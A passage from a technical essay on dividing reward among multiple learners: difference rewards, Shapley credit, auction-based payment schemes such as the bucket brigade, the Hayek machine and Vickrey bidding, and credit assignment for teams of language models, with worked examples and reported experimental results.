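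Difference rewards need not add up to the objective. Two robots at the crate each have a difference reward of 0.9, since neither could lift it alone, so their rewards total 1.8 even though moving the crate is worth only 0.9. This doesn't matter for a program, whose reward is just a number, but it does in an auction or any other scheme where someone has to fund the rewards.

### Choosing what to subtract

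Removing the learner is one way to compute the baseline, but any baseline that doesn't depend on the learner's own action keeps the reward aligned, so the designer can choose the one with the least noise. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* compares two. The "Wonderful Life Utility" subtracts the objective computed with the learner's action removed or replaced by a fixed one. The "Aristocrat Utility" subtracts the average objective over the actions the learner might have taken.

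Suppose both robots choose between the boxes and the crate at even odds. Robot A's possible rewards are:

| Joint action (A, B) | Shared reward | Objective without A | Difference reward | Reward relative to A's average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crate, crate | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.20 |
| crate, boxes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| boxes, crate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| boxes, boxes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 |

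All three rewards push A towards the crate equally strongly on average, but their noise differs. After subtracting each reward's overall average, the mean squared value is 0.027 for the shared reward, 0.127 for the difference reward and 0.021 for the reward relative to the average action. The difference reward, which removes A, is noisier than the shared reward because A gets credit for the whole crate whenever B happens to be there. Removing a learner works best when the learners' contributions are nearly separate, which they are not in this example.

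Wolpert and Tumer report that a baseline close to the learner's average action almost always gives better results than removal. But that average depends on the learner's current probabilities, which change as it learns. One way to avoid this is to calculate the average with fixed probabilities.

### A crowded bar and a box of faulty devices

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on 168 simulated agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), so six visitors are ideal and a packed night is almost worthless. Much like Claus and Boutilier's agents, these agents learn from running estimates of each night's reward.

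There are far too many agents for all seven nights to be good. The best plan sends six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, for a total value of 13.24. If visitors split each night's value equally, each gets e^(−x/6), where x is the number attending that night, so any agent gains by moving to an emptier night. Agents keep moving until about 24 attend each night, and the total is only about 3.1.

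With the difference reward, an agent that left the packed night to become the seventh visitor on another night would lower the other night's value by 0.027. Staying in the crowd does almost no harm, so the 132 agents on the packed night stay there.

In a typical run, the average total after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the shared reward and 3.25 with the equal split. The shared reward eventually reached the best plan, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night had value, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. The difference reward also requires less information, because an agent has to know only the attendance on its own night. With the shared reward, someone has to collect the attendance figures for all seven nights and broadcast the result.

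Both aligned rewards reached the best plan in the bar experiment, so it is mainly a test of learnability. Tumer and Wolpert chose a harder search problem in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Each agent controls one measuring device with a fixed error and decides whether to include it in a set. The errors in the set should cancel out so that their average is as close to zero as possible.

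In runs of 200 rounds with 100 devices, agents rewarded relative to their average action did best. Agents with the shared reward did worse than a simple search that kept a new set only if it beat the best one so far. The best agents' lead over this search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000. Extra devices helped every other method, including a reward with a fixed baseline, only about as much as they helped random choice.

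Difference rewards have also worked in simulated data networks. In Braess' paradox, adding capacity to a network reduces the traffic that gets through, which can happen because each router's choice may slow down the rest. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) reports that the paradox badly hurt performance under the standard method, in which each router sends data by the shortest path, but that routers with designed rewards almost always avoided it.

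### What alignment leaves open

Learners with perfectly aligned rewards can still settle on an inferior outcome. Chapman, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Convergent Learning Algorithms for Unknown Reward Games*, point out that the pure equilibria under such rewards are local optima of the objective. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, notes that no learner can improve the objective from such an equilibrium by changing its own action alone, but a joint change might.

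In an aligned system, no learner can raise its own reward by lowering the objective, but the learners can still settle on a worse outcome than they could reach together. This counts against Wolpert and colleagues' conclusion that such a system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone's pursuit of reward leaves everyone worse off. For example, two robots on the boxes each get a difference reward of 0.1, and either would get 0 if it left for the crate alone. They can therefore stay at the boxes, although both would get 0.9 if they went to the crate together. Likewise, the three learners in the Goore game would still drift from even odds to the mode worth 0.8.

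The designer also has to estimate the objective in a situation that never occurred. In the bar example this takes one line of arithmetic, but in a system that unfolds over time, removing a learner at the start could change everything that follows. The designer can rerun the system without the learner, which may take a lot of computation. Wolpert and colleagues instead set everything the learner influenced to a fixed value and recalculate the objective as a baseline, whether or not that situation could arise. This requires knowing what the learner influenced. If the designer misses something, the baseline still depends on the learner's action and the reward may no longer be aligned.

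*Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* (Wolpert and Lawson, 2001) shows how to avoid rerunning the system when it is linear. The final state is then a fixed matrix times the starting state, so a learner's effect on it is the learner's starting action times one column of the matrix. The designer can subtract this effect from the observed result. In simulations with 50 agents, some rewards that were not fully aligned but had clearer signals consistently did better than their aligned counterparts. In a run of limited length, a slightly misaligned reward can do less harm than a very noisy one.

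### When only one agent's answer counts

Designers who train teams of language models face the same choice of rewards. A run can take a hundred turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and end in a single verdict of success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for dividing the credit for such outcomes. Of its 56 core methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, only four deal with several agents.

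*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses teams in which several models answer the same question. A program called a router scores the answers and picks one to deploy, and only that answer earns a reward. One simple rule, winner-take-all, gives the reward only to the agent that produced it.

In their two-agent example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's 20 per cent of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two answers, the team earns 0.8R₁ + 0.2R₂ on average. Without agent 1, it would earn R₂, so agent 1's contribution is 0.8(R₁ − R₂).

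| Correct answers | Average shared reward | Winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1's winner-take-all reward equals its contribution plus the reward it takes from agent 2. When both answers are correct, agent 1 earns a reward while adding nothing, like a second swindler in the rich district.

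The general result follows in three steps.

1. Let U_i be agent i's expected reward from having its answer picked. The team's expected reward is the sum of all the U_i.
2. Winner-take-all adjusts agent i along the slope of U_i, but the right direction is the slope of the whole sum.
3. The error is therefore minus the slope of the competitors' combined reward, which is exactly the reward that agent i's change takes from them.

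Suppose agent 1 is right 60 per cent of the time and its only competitor is right 90 per cent of the time. The router picks agent 1 with probability s, whether or not its answer is right. Under winner-take-all, agent 1's average reward is 0.6s and the team's is 0.9 − 0.3s. If agent 1 learns a style that the router scores more highly, without getting more answers right, s increases, so agent 1's reward rises and the team's falls.

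The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers. Ben-Gal and Tong also simulated eight small systems where they could calculate every slope exactly, and winner-take-all ended below the shared reward in all eight.

### Where the noise comes from

As with REINFORCE, a baseline that ignores the agent's own output doesn't change the average update, so subtracting one can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong divide the noise in an agent's updates into three parts:

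- a floor that remains even with the best baseline
- an amount that grows with the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one
- noise from the router's random pick and from any estimates in the signal

The robots' figures divide in the same way but without the last part, because the two robots' actions fully determine their rewards. With the overall averages subtracted, the shared reward adds 0.006 to the floor of 0.021, and the difference reward adds 0.106.

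Ben-Gal and Tong trained small language models (Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The main difficulty in practice was estimating what the unpicked answers would have earned, because only the picked answer gets a grade. Their first estimator corrects its predictions by dividing by the probability that the router picks each answer. If that probability is 1 per cent, a prediction error can be multiplied by 100 when the router does pick the answer.

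Early in training, this estimate made updates 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward did. Later, when the router had become confident, it made them 15.4 times as noisy. The exact contribution, which requires grading every answer, would have had 0.26 times the noise of the shared reward early and 0.48 times later. A revised signal dropped the troublesome division and predicted whether an answer was correct from how many other answers agreed with it. Its noise was 0.66 times that of the shared reward early and 0.80 times later.

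The revised signal showed no clear advantage when training three agents. Over seven runs of 500 updates each, average accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the revised signal, 3.4 with the first estimator and 4.6 with the shared reward, but these differences were too small to show which method was best. With only three agents, the shared reward was 1.4 times as noisy as the revised signal, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise.

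For nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong used a router that picks at random with equal odds, which keeps the division in the first estimator under control. For one of the agents' roles, the contribution estimate had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents and 0.09 times with nine. Each team contained identical copies of an agent that learned from different signals, so the comparison was not affected by one team having better luck than another. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

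| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy with the contribution estimate beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest rate in the table, four of the ten copies with the shared reward collapsed, meaning they ended more than 5 points below where they started. None of the copies with the contribution estimate collapsed at that rate. At even higher rates, all three signals lowered accuracy on average.

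The contribution estimate also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, not enough to rule out chance. The random router favours winner-take-all by removing its bias. It also keeps the nine agents from really competing, so the experiment is good evidence about noise but not about how these signals would compare under a router that judges the answers. In the experiment with three agents and a learned router, the bias was too small to distinguish from statistical error.

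### Removing a partner from the conversation

Agents in many teams work in sequence instead of competing. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) study a pair in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Under a shared reward, a Thinker whose reasoning adds nothing still earns the full reward whenever the Solver is right.

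Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the notes. The Thinker's raw credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for the Solver's answer alone. If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker gets 1 when its notes turn a wrong answer into a correct one, −1 when they turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and 0 when they make no difference to correctness. The Solver's answer alone doesn't depend on the notes, so this is an aligned difference reward. The Solver can't have a difference reward of its own, because there would be no answer without the Solver. Its reward combines the pair's result with the result it gets alone.

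Li and colleagues trained pairs of small open models on mathematics problems, using an optimizer called GRPO, which compares several attempts at each problem. Accuracy, in per cent, on two of the test sets was:

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
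| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better for all four models on MATH500, but by only 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and each figure comes from a single training run. The larger differences on AMC23 are 4 to 6 problems out of 40. With a different optimizer and another model, Olmo 3 7B, CCPO scored lower on MATH500 than the shared reward did, at 84.4 per cent compared with 87.0. CCPO also uses more computation, because the system has to generate and check the extra answers, and the comparisons don't account for this.

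The Solvers did learn to use the notes. Taking the Thinker away after training lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three pairs that Li and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether CCPO's signal is also less noisy, because GRPO usually divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which can add noise. Ben-Gal and Tong's revised signal was less noisy than the shared reward before this division and 1.92 times as noisy after it.

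Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it sent. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that this shifts the credit for every message the agent could have sent at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But the shift differs between agents, so comparing credit across agents can be misleading. The C3 method estimates the value of single messages by removing or replacing them one at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that C3 needs more computation as the run gets longer and the number of messages grows.

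The designer can't always avoid this work by estimating credit from old logs. Zhang proves that text logs can leave even the sign of the credit unknown. Suppose an agent takes action 1 when a hidden coin shows heads and action 0 when it shows tails, and every run succeeds. The logs would be the same whether action 1 always works and action 0 fails on heads, or action 0 always works and action 1 fails on tails. On average, action 1 is better in the first case and worse in the second. To find out which case holds, the designer has to restore the same starting state, including whatever was hidden, and try both actions.

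### Shapley credit

When agents depend on each other, an agent's contribution also depends on who else is present. A robot at the crate contributes 0.9 if its partner is there and 0 if not. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of agents, v(S) is what group S achieves without the others, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The values add up to what the whole team achieves, which makes them attractive as a fair division.

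Shapley credit divides the total fairly, but it can still be a bad reward. Two robots at the crate get 0.45 each, because whichever arrives first adds 0 and the other adds 0.9. Two robots on the boxes get 0.3 each, the average of 0.5 and 0.1. If one is on the boxes and the other is at the crate, they get 0.5 and 0. These are the same rewards the robots had at the start, which lead both to carry boxes. In the district game, Shapley credit splits each district's yield equally among the swindlers there, so the total goes back to 420 roubles.

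Ben-Gal and Tong explain when this can happen. If the calculation deletes the missing agents, only an agent's contribution to the full team is guaranteed to give the right average update. If it instead averages over what the missing agents would normally do, every contribution gives the right update, and so does their Shapley average.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose dividing a language-model team's score among its agents by Shapley value, then dividing each agent's share among its messages. They describe the proposal as conceptual and leave testing to future work. If two agents can each do the whole job alone, Shapley value gives each half the credit, so an agent that duplicates another's work earns as much as the original, contrary to the paper's argument that duplication earns almost nothing.

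Full Shapley values take a lot of computation, because ten agents can form 1,024 groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces and tests SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner assigns tasks to workers. Although SHARP is named after Shapley values, it removes one worker at a time from the complete team, so its credit is closer to a difference reward than to a full Shapley value. This credit avoids the problem with equal splits. SHARP adds it to a shared reward for the final answer and a reward for valid use of tools.

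SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, which relies on a shared reward. The two methods also differ in the tool reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credit. The planner's part of the credit is the average of its workers' positive contributions. An odd side effect is that a plan that fails if any worker drops out earns the planner more credit than an equally successful plan with a spare worker.

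Dividing credit well also can't correct a badly chosen objective. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley credit for copies of one model that pool their claims about a question, and works out when an extra claim raises the team's expected score. If the score is the share of all true findings that the team reports, any claim with some chance of being true raises it, so the team gains by reporting almost everything. The F1 score also penalises false claims, so adding a claim helps only if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. A team with a score of 0.6 should leave out any claim less than 30 per cent likely to be true.

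## Can payments between learners replace a designed reward?

A difference reward requires working out, for each learner, what the group would have achieved without that learner. Payments between learners avoid this calculation. The environment rewards only the learner that finishes the task, and each learner pays the one before it for setting up the opportunity. The designer then has to make sure that learners pay only for work that helps the group.

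*Local Responsibility*, a section of Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, shows how rewarding workers for following instructions can go wrong. Alice, who owns a wholesale store, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells a salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles wins a large and profitable order, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver. Under what Minsky calls local reward, Bill rewards Charles for doing as he was told. Under global reward, Charles gets nothing, because the order did nothing for Alice.

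Minsky thinks both schemes are useful. Local reward is easy to build and lets many parts learn different things at once. Global reward is slower because parts often learn nothing from an experience, but in time it could teach Charles to check the stock himself. Minsky considers global reward appropriate when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland's bucket brigade, from the 1980s, is a form of local reward. Grefenstette (1988) analyses a simple version in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*. Each learner is a rule that applies one operation in certain states and has a number called its strength. All the rules that fit the current state bid a fixed fraction of their strength, and one wins with a probability proportional to its bid. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, and the last rule in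 the chain collects the outside reward. Grefenstette proves that if the strengths settle, every rule in a chain has the same strength, so the final reward reaches even the earliest rule.

He also gives an example in which a rule earns a lot by leading the system to failure. Half of the runs start in state A, where a chain of rules ends with a final rule that earns 1000. The other half start in state B and come to a fork. One branch earns 300. The other leads to a state where the same final rule acts but earns nothing. We can calculate where the strengths settle:

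1. Let p be the fraction of runs from B that take the worthless branch. The final rule then earns 1000 in every run from A and 0 in a fraction p of the runs from B, so its strength S is 1000/(1 + p).
2. The rule that leads into the worthless branch receives its pay from the final rule, so its strength is also S. The competing rule at the fork has a strength of 300.
3. Rules win in proportion to their bids, so p = S/(S + 300).
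4. The solution is S = 600 and p = 2/3.

Two-thirds of the runs from B therefore end with no reward, and the average reward is 550. Grefenstette's simulation averaged 526 out of a possible 650. Profit sharing, which credits every rule in a run according to the final reward, averaged 628. In a larger test with eight decisions per run and a maximum reward of 1000, profit sharing scored 632, the bucket brigade 468 and random choice 250.

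The rule at the fork is in the same position as Charles. Its buyer pays the same price in both states because its bid doesn't depend on the state. The buyer still breaks even, since its gains in the good state cover its losses in the bad one.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, replaces fixed rules with small computer programs that can calculate a different bid for each state. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which the programs begin as random code. In each auction, every program simulates its own actions and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that estimate, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any outside reward plus the next winning bid. Programs that grow rich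 produce mutated copies, and the system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital. A program's code doesn't change, so learning happens mostly through changes in the population.

Baum and Durdanovic require that everything of value belong to some program, that trades be voluntary, and that whatever one program pays, another receives. Payments between programs then cancel out, so the programs' total profit equals the reward from outside, less a small tax on computing time. If the existing programs make only profitable trades, a new program can earn money only by increasing the total reward.

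When these conditions fail, programs can profit without contributing. In Holland's full system, many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. Baum and Durdanovic ran versions of their system that broke the rule on payments. The programs learned to exploit any way to create money instead of solving the problem, and when money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed into programs that acted almost at random.

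The main test was to copy a stack of coloured blocks, with a reward only at the end. When the system had a built-in count of correctly placed blocks, its best run solved almost 90 per cent of problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Without the count, it managed stacks of about 50. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried reached at most eight blocks, even with the count. In a control experiment, they chose each winner with a probability proportional to its bid, as in the bucket brigade, and the system never got beyond six blocks. The original system also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube before its progress stopped.

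### An auction with truthful bids

In the bucket brigade and the Hayek machine, winners pay their own bids, so a learner gains by bidding as little as possible while still winning. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price, or Vickrey, auction. Each learner has one fixed action and learns only how much to bid for the right to take it.

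1. All the learners observe the current state and bid.
2. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid.
3. It receives any outside reward for its action, plus the highest bid in the next auction.
4. The losers receive nothing and pay nothing.

The winner's reward is therefore

outside reward + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction),

where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later income.

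Suppose winning is worth v to a learner and the highest competing bid is m. If the learner wins, it gains v − m whatever it bid, so its bid affects only whether it wins. A bid of v wins when that gain would be positive and loses when it would be negative, so no other bid can do better.

In this auction the value of winning, v, depends on what later learners will bid, so Chang and colleagues work backwards. At the last step, v is the outside reward, and truthful bidding is best. One step earlier, the learners can expect truthful bids to follow, so v is the outside reward plus the value of the best action at the last step. Repeating this back to the start makes each truthful bid equal to the total future reward from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The highest bidder is then always the learner with the best action.

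Chang and colleagues prove that these bids are a Nash equilibrium. In tasks of limited length, they are also the only bids left after repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future and that learners know what winning is worth to them. Chang and colleagues also give every learner a duplicate with the same action, so that the price a winner pays equals its own bid.

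### Why the learners need duplicates

An invented warehouse task with two steps shows what can happen without duplicates. In the first step, a sorter and a wrapper bid for a pallet. If the sorter wins, a truck can then deliver the sorted pallet for a reward of 1, or a returns van can take it back for 0.4. If the wrapper wins, a courier can then deliver the wrapped pallet for 0.6, or a bicycle can do it for 0.5. The first step earns no reward, and later rewards are not discounted. The best plan is to sort the pallet and send it by truck.

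With duplicates, the two trucks each bid 1, so the winner pays the sorter 1. The two couriers each bid 0.6, so the wrapper would receive 0.6. The sorter can therefore outbid the wrapper, and the group earns 1.

Without duplicates, the courier's closest competitor is the bicycle, so the courier could bid 5, pay only 0.5, and still make a profit of 0.1. If the wrapper receives the highest bid, it expects 5 for a wrapped pallet and outbids the sorter. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. The designer could prevent the bubble by passing on only what the winner pays, but then the sorter would receive 0.4 and the wrapper 0.5.

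| Arrangement | Sorter receives | Wrapper receives | First winner | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, truthful bids | 1 | 0.6 | Sorter | **1** |
| No duplicates, highest bid passed on, courier bids 5 | 1 | 5 | Wrapper | 0.6 |
| No duplicates, second-highest bid passed on | 0.4 | 0.5 | Wrapper | 0.6 |

Duplicates are also meant to keep the group out of bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one learner and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither gains by changing its bid alone, because the second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2. Adding duplicates that also bid 0 would leave this equilibrium in place. But in most of Chang and colleagues' experiments, each pair of duplicates shares one bidding strategy, so both copies of the first learner would bid around 100, and the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1.

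### How the auction did in experiments

Chang and colleagues trained the bidders with a standard reinforcement learning method. In a one-step task with actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, learners with duplicates bid closer to those values than learners in a second-price auction without duplicates, an auction in which winners pay their own bids, or a version with no payments.

The next task was a row of states with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Without duplicates, passing on the second-highest bid made the bids decay almost to zero. Passing on the highest bid created a bubble in which the learner that moved left outbid the one that moved right. This happened even with duplicates, because the bids were partly random and the highest was usually above the second-highest. Using duplicates and passing on the second-highest bid worked best.

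In a third task, alternating between two states earned the most, 0.5 per step. Without duplicates, the learners got stuck in one state and earned 0.3 per step. The learner that kept the group there earned 0.3 and could resell the state at the second-highest bid of 0.5, so it was willing to pay about 0.8. The learner that should have moved the group on could resell the next state only for 0, so it bid just its immediate reward of 0.5.

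The auction also worked on a larger problem. Given an image of a rotated and shifted digit, the learners chose two of six transformations to make it readable to a fixed classifier. They received a reward of 1 if the classifier was right, and averaged 0.933. In a navigation task with three ready-made skills, the auction adapted to a new goal faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills.

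### Do learners find the truthful bids?

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but Chang and colleagues say that how such groups learn is still an open problem. One difficulty is that the equilibrium is not strict. In the warehouse task, the winning truck pays 1 to earn 1, so it and its duplicate both net nothing. If the duplicate lowered its bid to 0.2, it would still net nothing, so it would have no reason to return to 1. But its lower bid would cut the price to 0.4, the same as without a duplicate. Giannou and colleagues' results on strict equilibria imply that the types of learners they studied are not reliably drawn to one exact set of truthful bids, though they may still settle on bids that produce the same actions.

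In repeated auctions of a single item, learners can end up paying too little. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) simulates two learners in a second-price auction where the item is worth 1 to one and 0.5 to the other. The first learner wins almost every time, as it should, but pays about 0.27 on average instead of the other's value of 0.5. In a chain of auctions where each payment goes to the previous learner, that learner would receive only about half of what it should, and a learner offering a worse action could outbid it. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes such low prices as a degree of tacit collusion, and proves that the auction is not stable if players can also pay one another directly.

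Other results are more favourable. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) finds that bids become truthful when each bidder's value is redrawn at random every round. Competing bids are then random, so every bid has some chance of deciding the winner, which gives truthful bidding a slight advantage. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) finds that when values are fixed, adding randomness to the auction itself can speed up convergence to truthful bids. In the one-step task, Chang and colleagues removed a random set of bidders in each round, which may have helped in the same way.

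The learning rule matters too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Q-learning bidders reach the standard equilibrium in second-price auctions but tend to collude when winners pay their own bids.

### An economy of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of learning to bid by fixing each agent's bid when it enters. The agents are copies of one language model with different instructions. Each winner pays its own bid to the previous winner. A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so that it wins at least once. The system replaces bankrupt agents with revised versions of them or with variations on the richest agents. Qi and colleagues also tried bids that change over time, but fixed bids worked best.

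The highest surviving bid in a recurring situation provably approaches the value of the best available agent, provided that average payoffs stay the same and good newcomers keep arriving. An agent's value includes what the next agent pays it, which can change whenever the population does. A group of colluding agents can also survive if it at least breaks even with everyone else, since payments within the group cancel.

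On a set of mathematics problems, the average run with Llama 3.1 8B agents scored 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent of one unrestricted agent using the same model, though the best run reached 57.0. On questions about company finances, the average was 52.5 per cent, against 45.0 for a single agent. This average fell to 48.0 per cent without the auction, and to 26.0 when failed agents were no longer replaced with revised versions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing failed agents, with a smaller contribution from the auction.

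### Sharing income with neighbours

Payments can also connect learners that act at the same time. In *Competition and Cooperation Mechanisms for Collective Behavior in Large Multi-Agent Systems*, Seredyński, Kulpa and Hoffmann (2022) simulate 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 grid. Each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors each get an amount *a* that the experimenters vary. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, every player copies the strategy of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour did better.

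When players could only always cooperate or always defect, about 91 per cent ended up cooperating if a was below roughly 0.25. Cooperation disappeared when a was 0.3 or higher. Seredyński and colleagues then let players share income. A player willing to share divided its payoff equally between itself and its willing neighbours, and players copied this willingness along with the strategy. With a = 0.4, final cooperation ranged from 4 to 80 per cent, depending on how many players were willing to share at the start. It rose sharply only when about 90 per cent or more were willing.

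A lone defector among cooperators shows why sharing helps. Without sharing, the defector averages 1.2 per game and its neighbours average 0.875, so they all copy it. If everyone shares, the defector ends up with 0.91 and its neighbours with 0.95 or 0.98, so it copies one of them.

These players imitate successful neighbours, so the experiment doesn't show what reward-inaction learners would do. But if sharing were compulsory, such learners would also have a reason to cooperate. A player's choice affects only its own income and that of its eight neighbours, and all of this income goes into pools the player draws from. With a = 0.4, cooperating would raise its average income by 0.09 if all its neighbours cooperated and by 0.04 if they all defected. This works like a common fund with nine members, so the effect of a player's own choice doesn't shrink as the grid grows. Voluntary sharing doesn't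 guarantee this reason to cooperate, because a defector that opts out keeps its whole 1.2.

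## Which learning rules can reach the best outcome?

Shared rewards and difference rewards can leave learners at an inferior mode. In the three-learner Goore game, moving from all B to all A would raise the reward from 0.8 to 1, but if the learners switch one at a time, it first falls to 0.5 and then to 0.2. To leave the inferior mode, they must either accept lower rewards for a while or happen to switch together. Several learning rules allow them to do one or the other, but the rules differ in how much each learner must know and how long the team has to wait.

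### Longer memory

Tsetlin automata change their actions least often where the reward is highest, and a larger memory increases the difference.

Suppose each reward in the Goore game is a chance of winning, reduced by a tenth to 0.9, 0.18, 0.45 and 0.72. (Automata that always won at the best outcome would never leave it, whatever their memory.) While the other two keep their actions, one automaton stays with its own action for this many rounds on average:

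| Memory N | All three on A | All three on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 910 | 36 |
| 5 | 74,000 | 250 |
| 8 | 54 million | 4,300 |

Varshavsky and Pospelov identify the most stable joint action in a Goore game with the one that brings the highest reward, and they report that automata come to spend their time in it as their memory grows. The automata need no information beyond their own wins and losses. A calculation from average rewards alone would wrongly predict that the automata always divide evenly between the two actions, because they all have the same chance of a penalty in any given round.

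The length of one automaton's stay doesn't always determine which outcome lasts longest. If leaving an inferior outcome brings very heavy penalties, the automaton that left may return before the others have moved towards their own borders, so the inferior outcome could outlast a better one. Gurvich's disproofs of earlier solutions for common-fund games are another reason for caution.

Waiting for the best outcome can also lose more than the outcome gains. Varshavsky and Pospelov compare it to a routine that raises a computer's capacity by 5 per cent but takes two hours a day to run, so the computer does nearly 4 per cent less work than before (they give 3).

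### Estimating the rewards

Estimator algorithms, which Thathachar and Sastry developed in the 1980s, record the rewards from each action. In the best-known version, the pursuit algorithm, a learner stores each action's average reward. After every round, it shifts its probabilities slightly towards the action with the highest average, even if it just took a different one. A single learner usually finds its best action much faster this way than with the reward-inaction rule, because one lucky reward hardly changes an average.

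This doesn't help a team find the best mode. At even odds in the three-learner game, B earns slightly more on average, so accurate estimates lead all three learners to choose B.

If each learner can also observe the others' actions, it can keep a separate average reward for each of the eight joint actions and move towards its own part in the best one. Learners that receive the same rewards have the same averages, so they all aim for the same joint action. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners also had this information, but didn't aim for the best joint action in this way.

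If the rewards are wins and losses, about 20 trials of each joint action are enough to tell one that always wins from one that wins 80 per cent of the time, since the second would win 20 times in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. Three learners who each choose between two actions at even odds need about 160 rounds to try each of their eight joint actions 20 times on average. Twenty such learners have over a million joint actions, so they would need about 21 million rounds.

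Learners that can't observe one another can use a simpler record, the highest reward each action has earned. This record ignores low rewards, in effect treating them as results of other learners' experiments. In the climbing game, the highest rewards for A's three actions are 11, 7 and 6, and for B's they are 11, 7 and 5. Both learners therefore choose their first action and earn 11, the outcome that Claus and Boutilier's learners missed.

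Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, review a method of this kind called distributed Q-learning. It provably reaches the best outcome if chance plays no part in the rewards or in how the situation changes. It fails when rewards are random. For example, if every reward is a win or a loss, each action soon has a win on record, and the records no longer distinguish good actions from bad. Two compromises are hysteretic learning, which gives bad results less weight than good ones, and lenient learning, which ignores bad results mainly at the start. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that only experiments support these compromises.

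### Exploration that never stops

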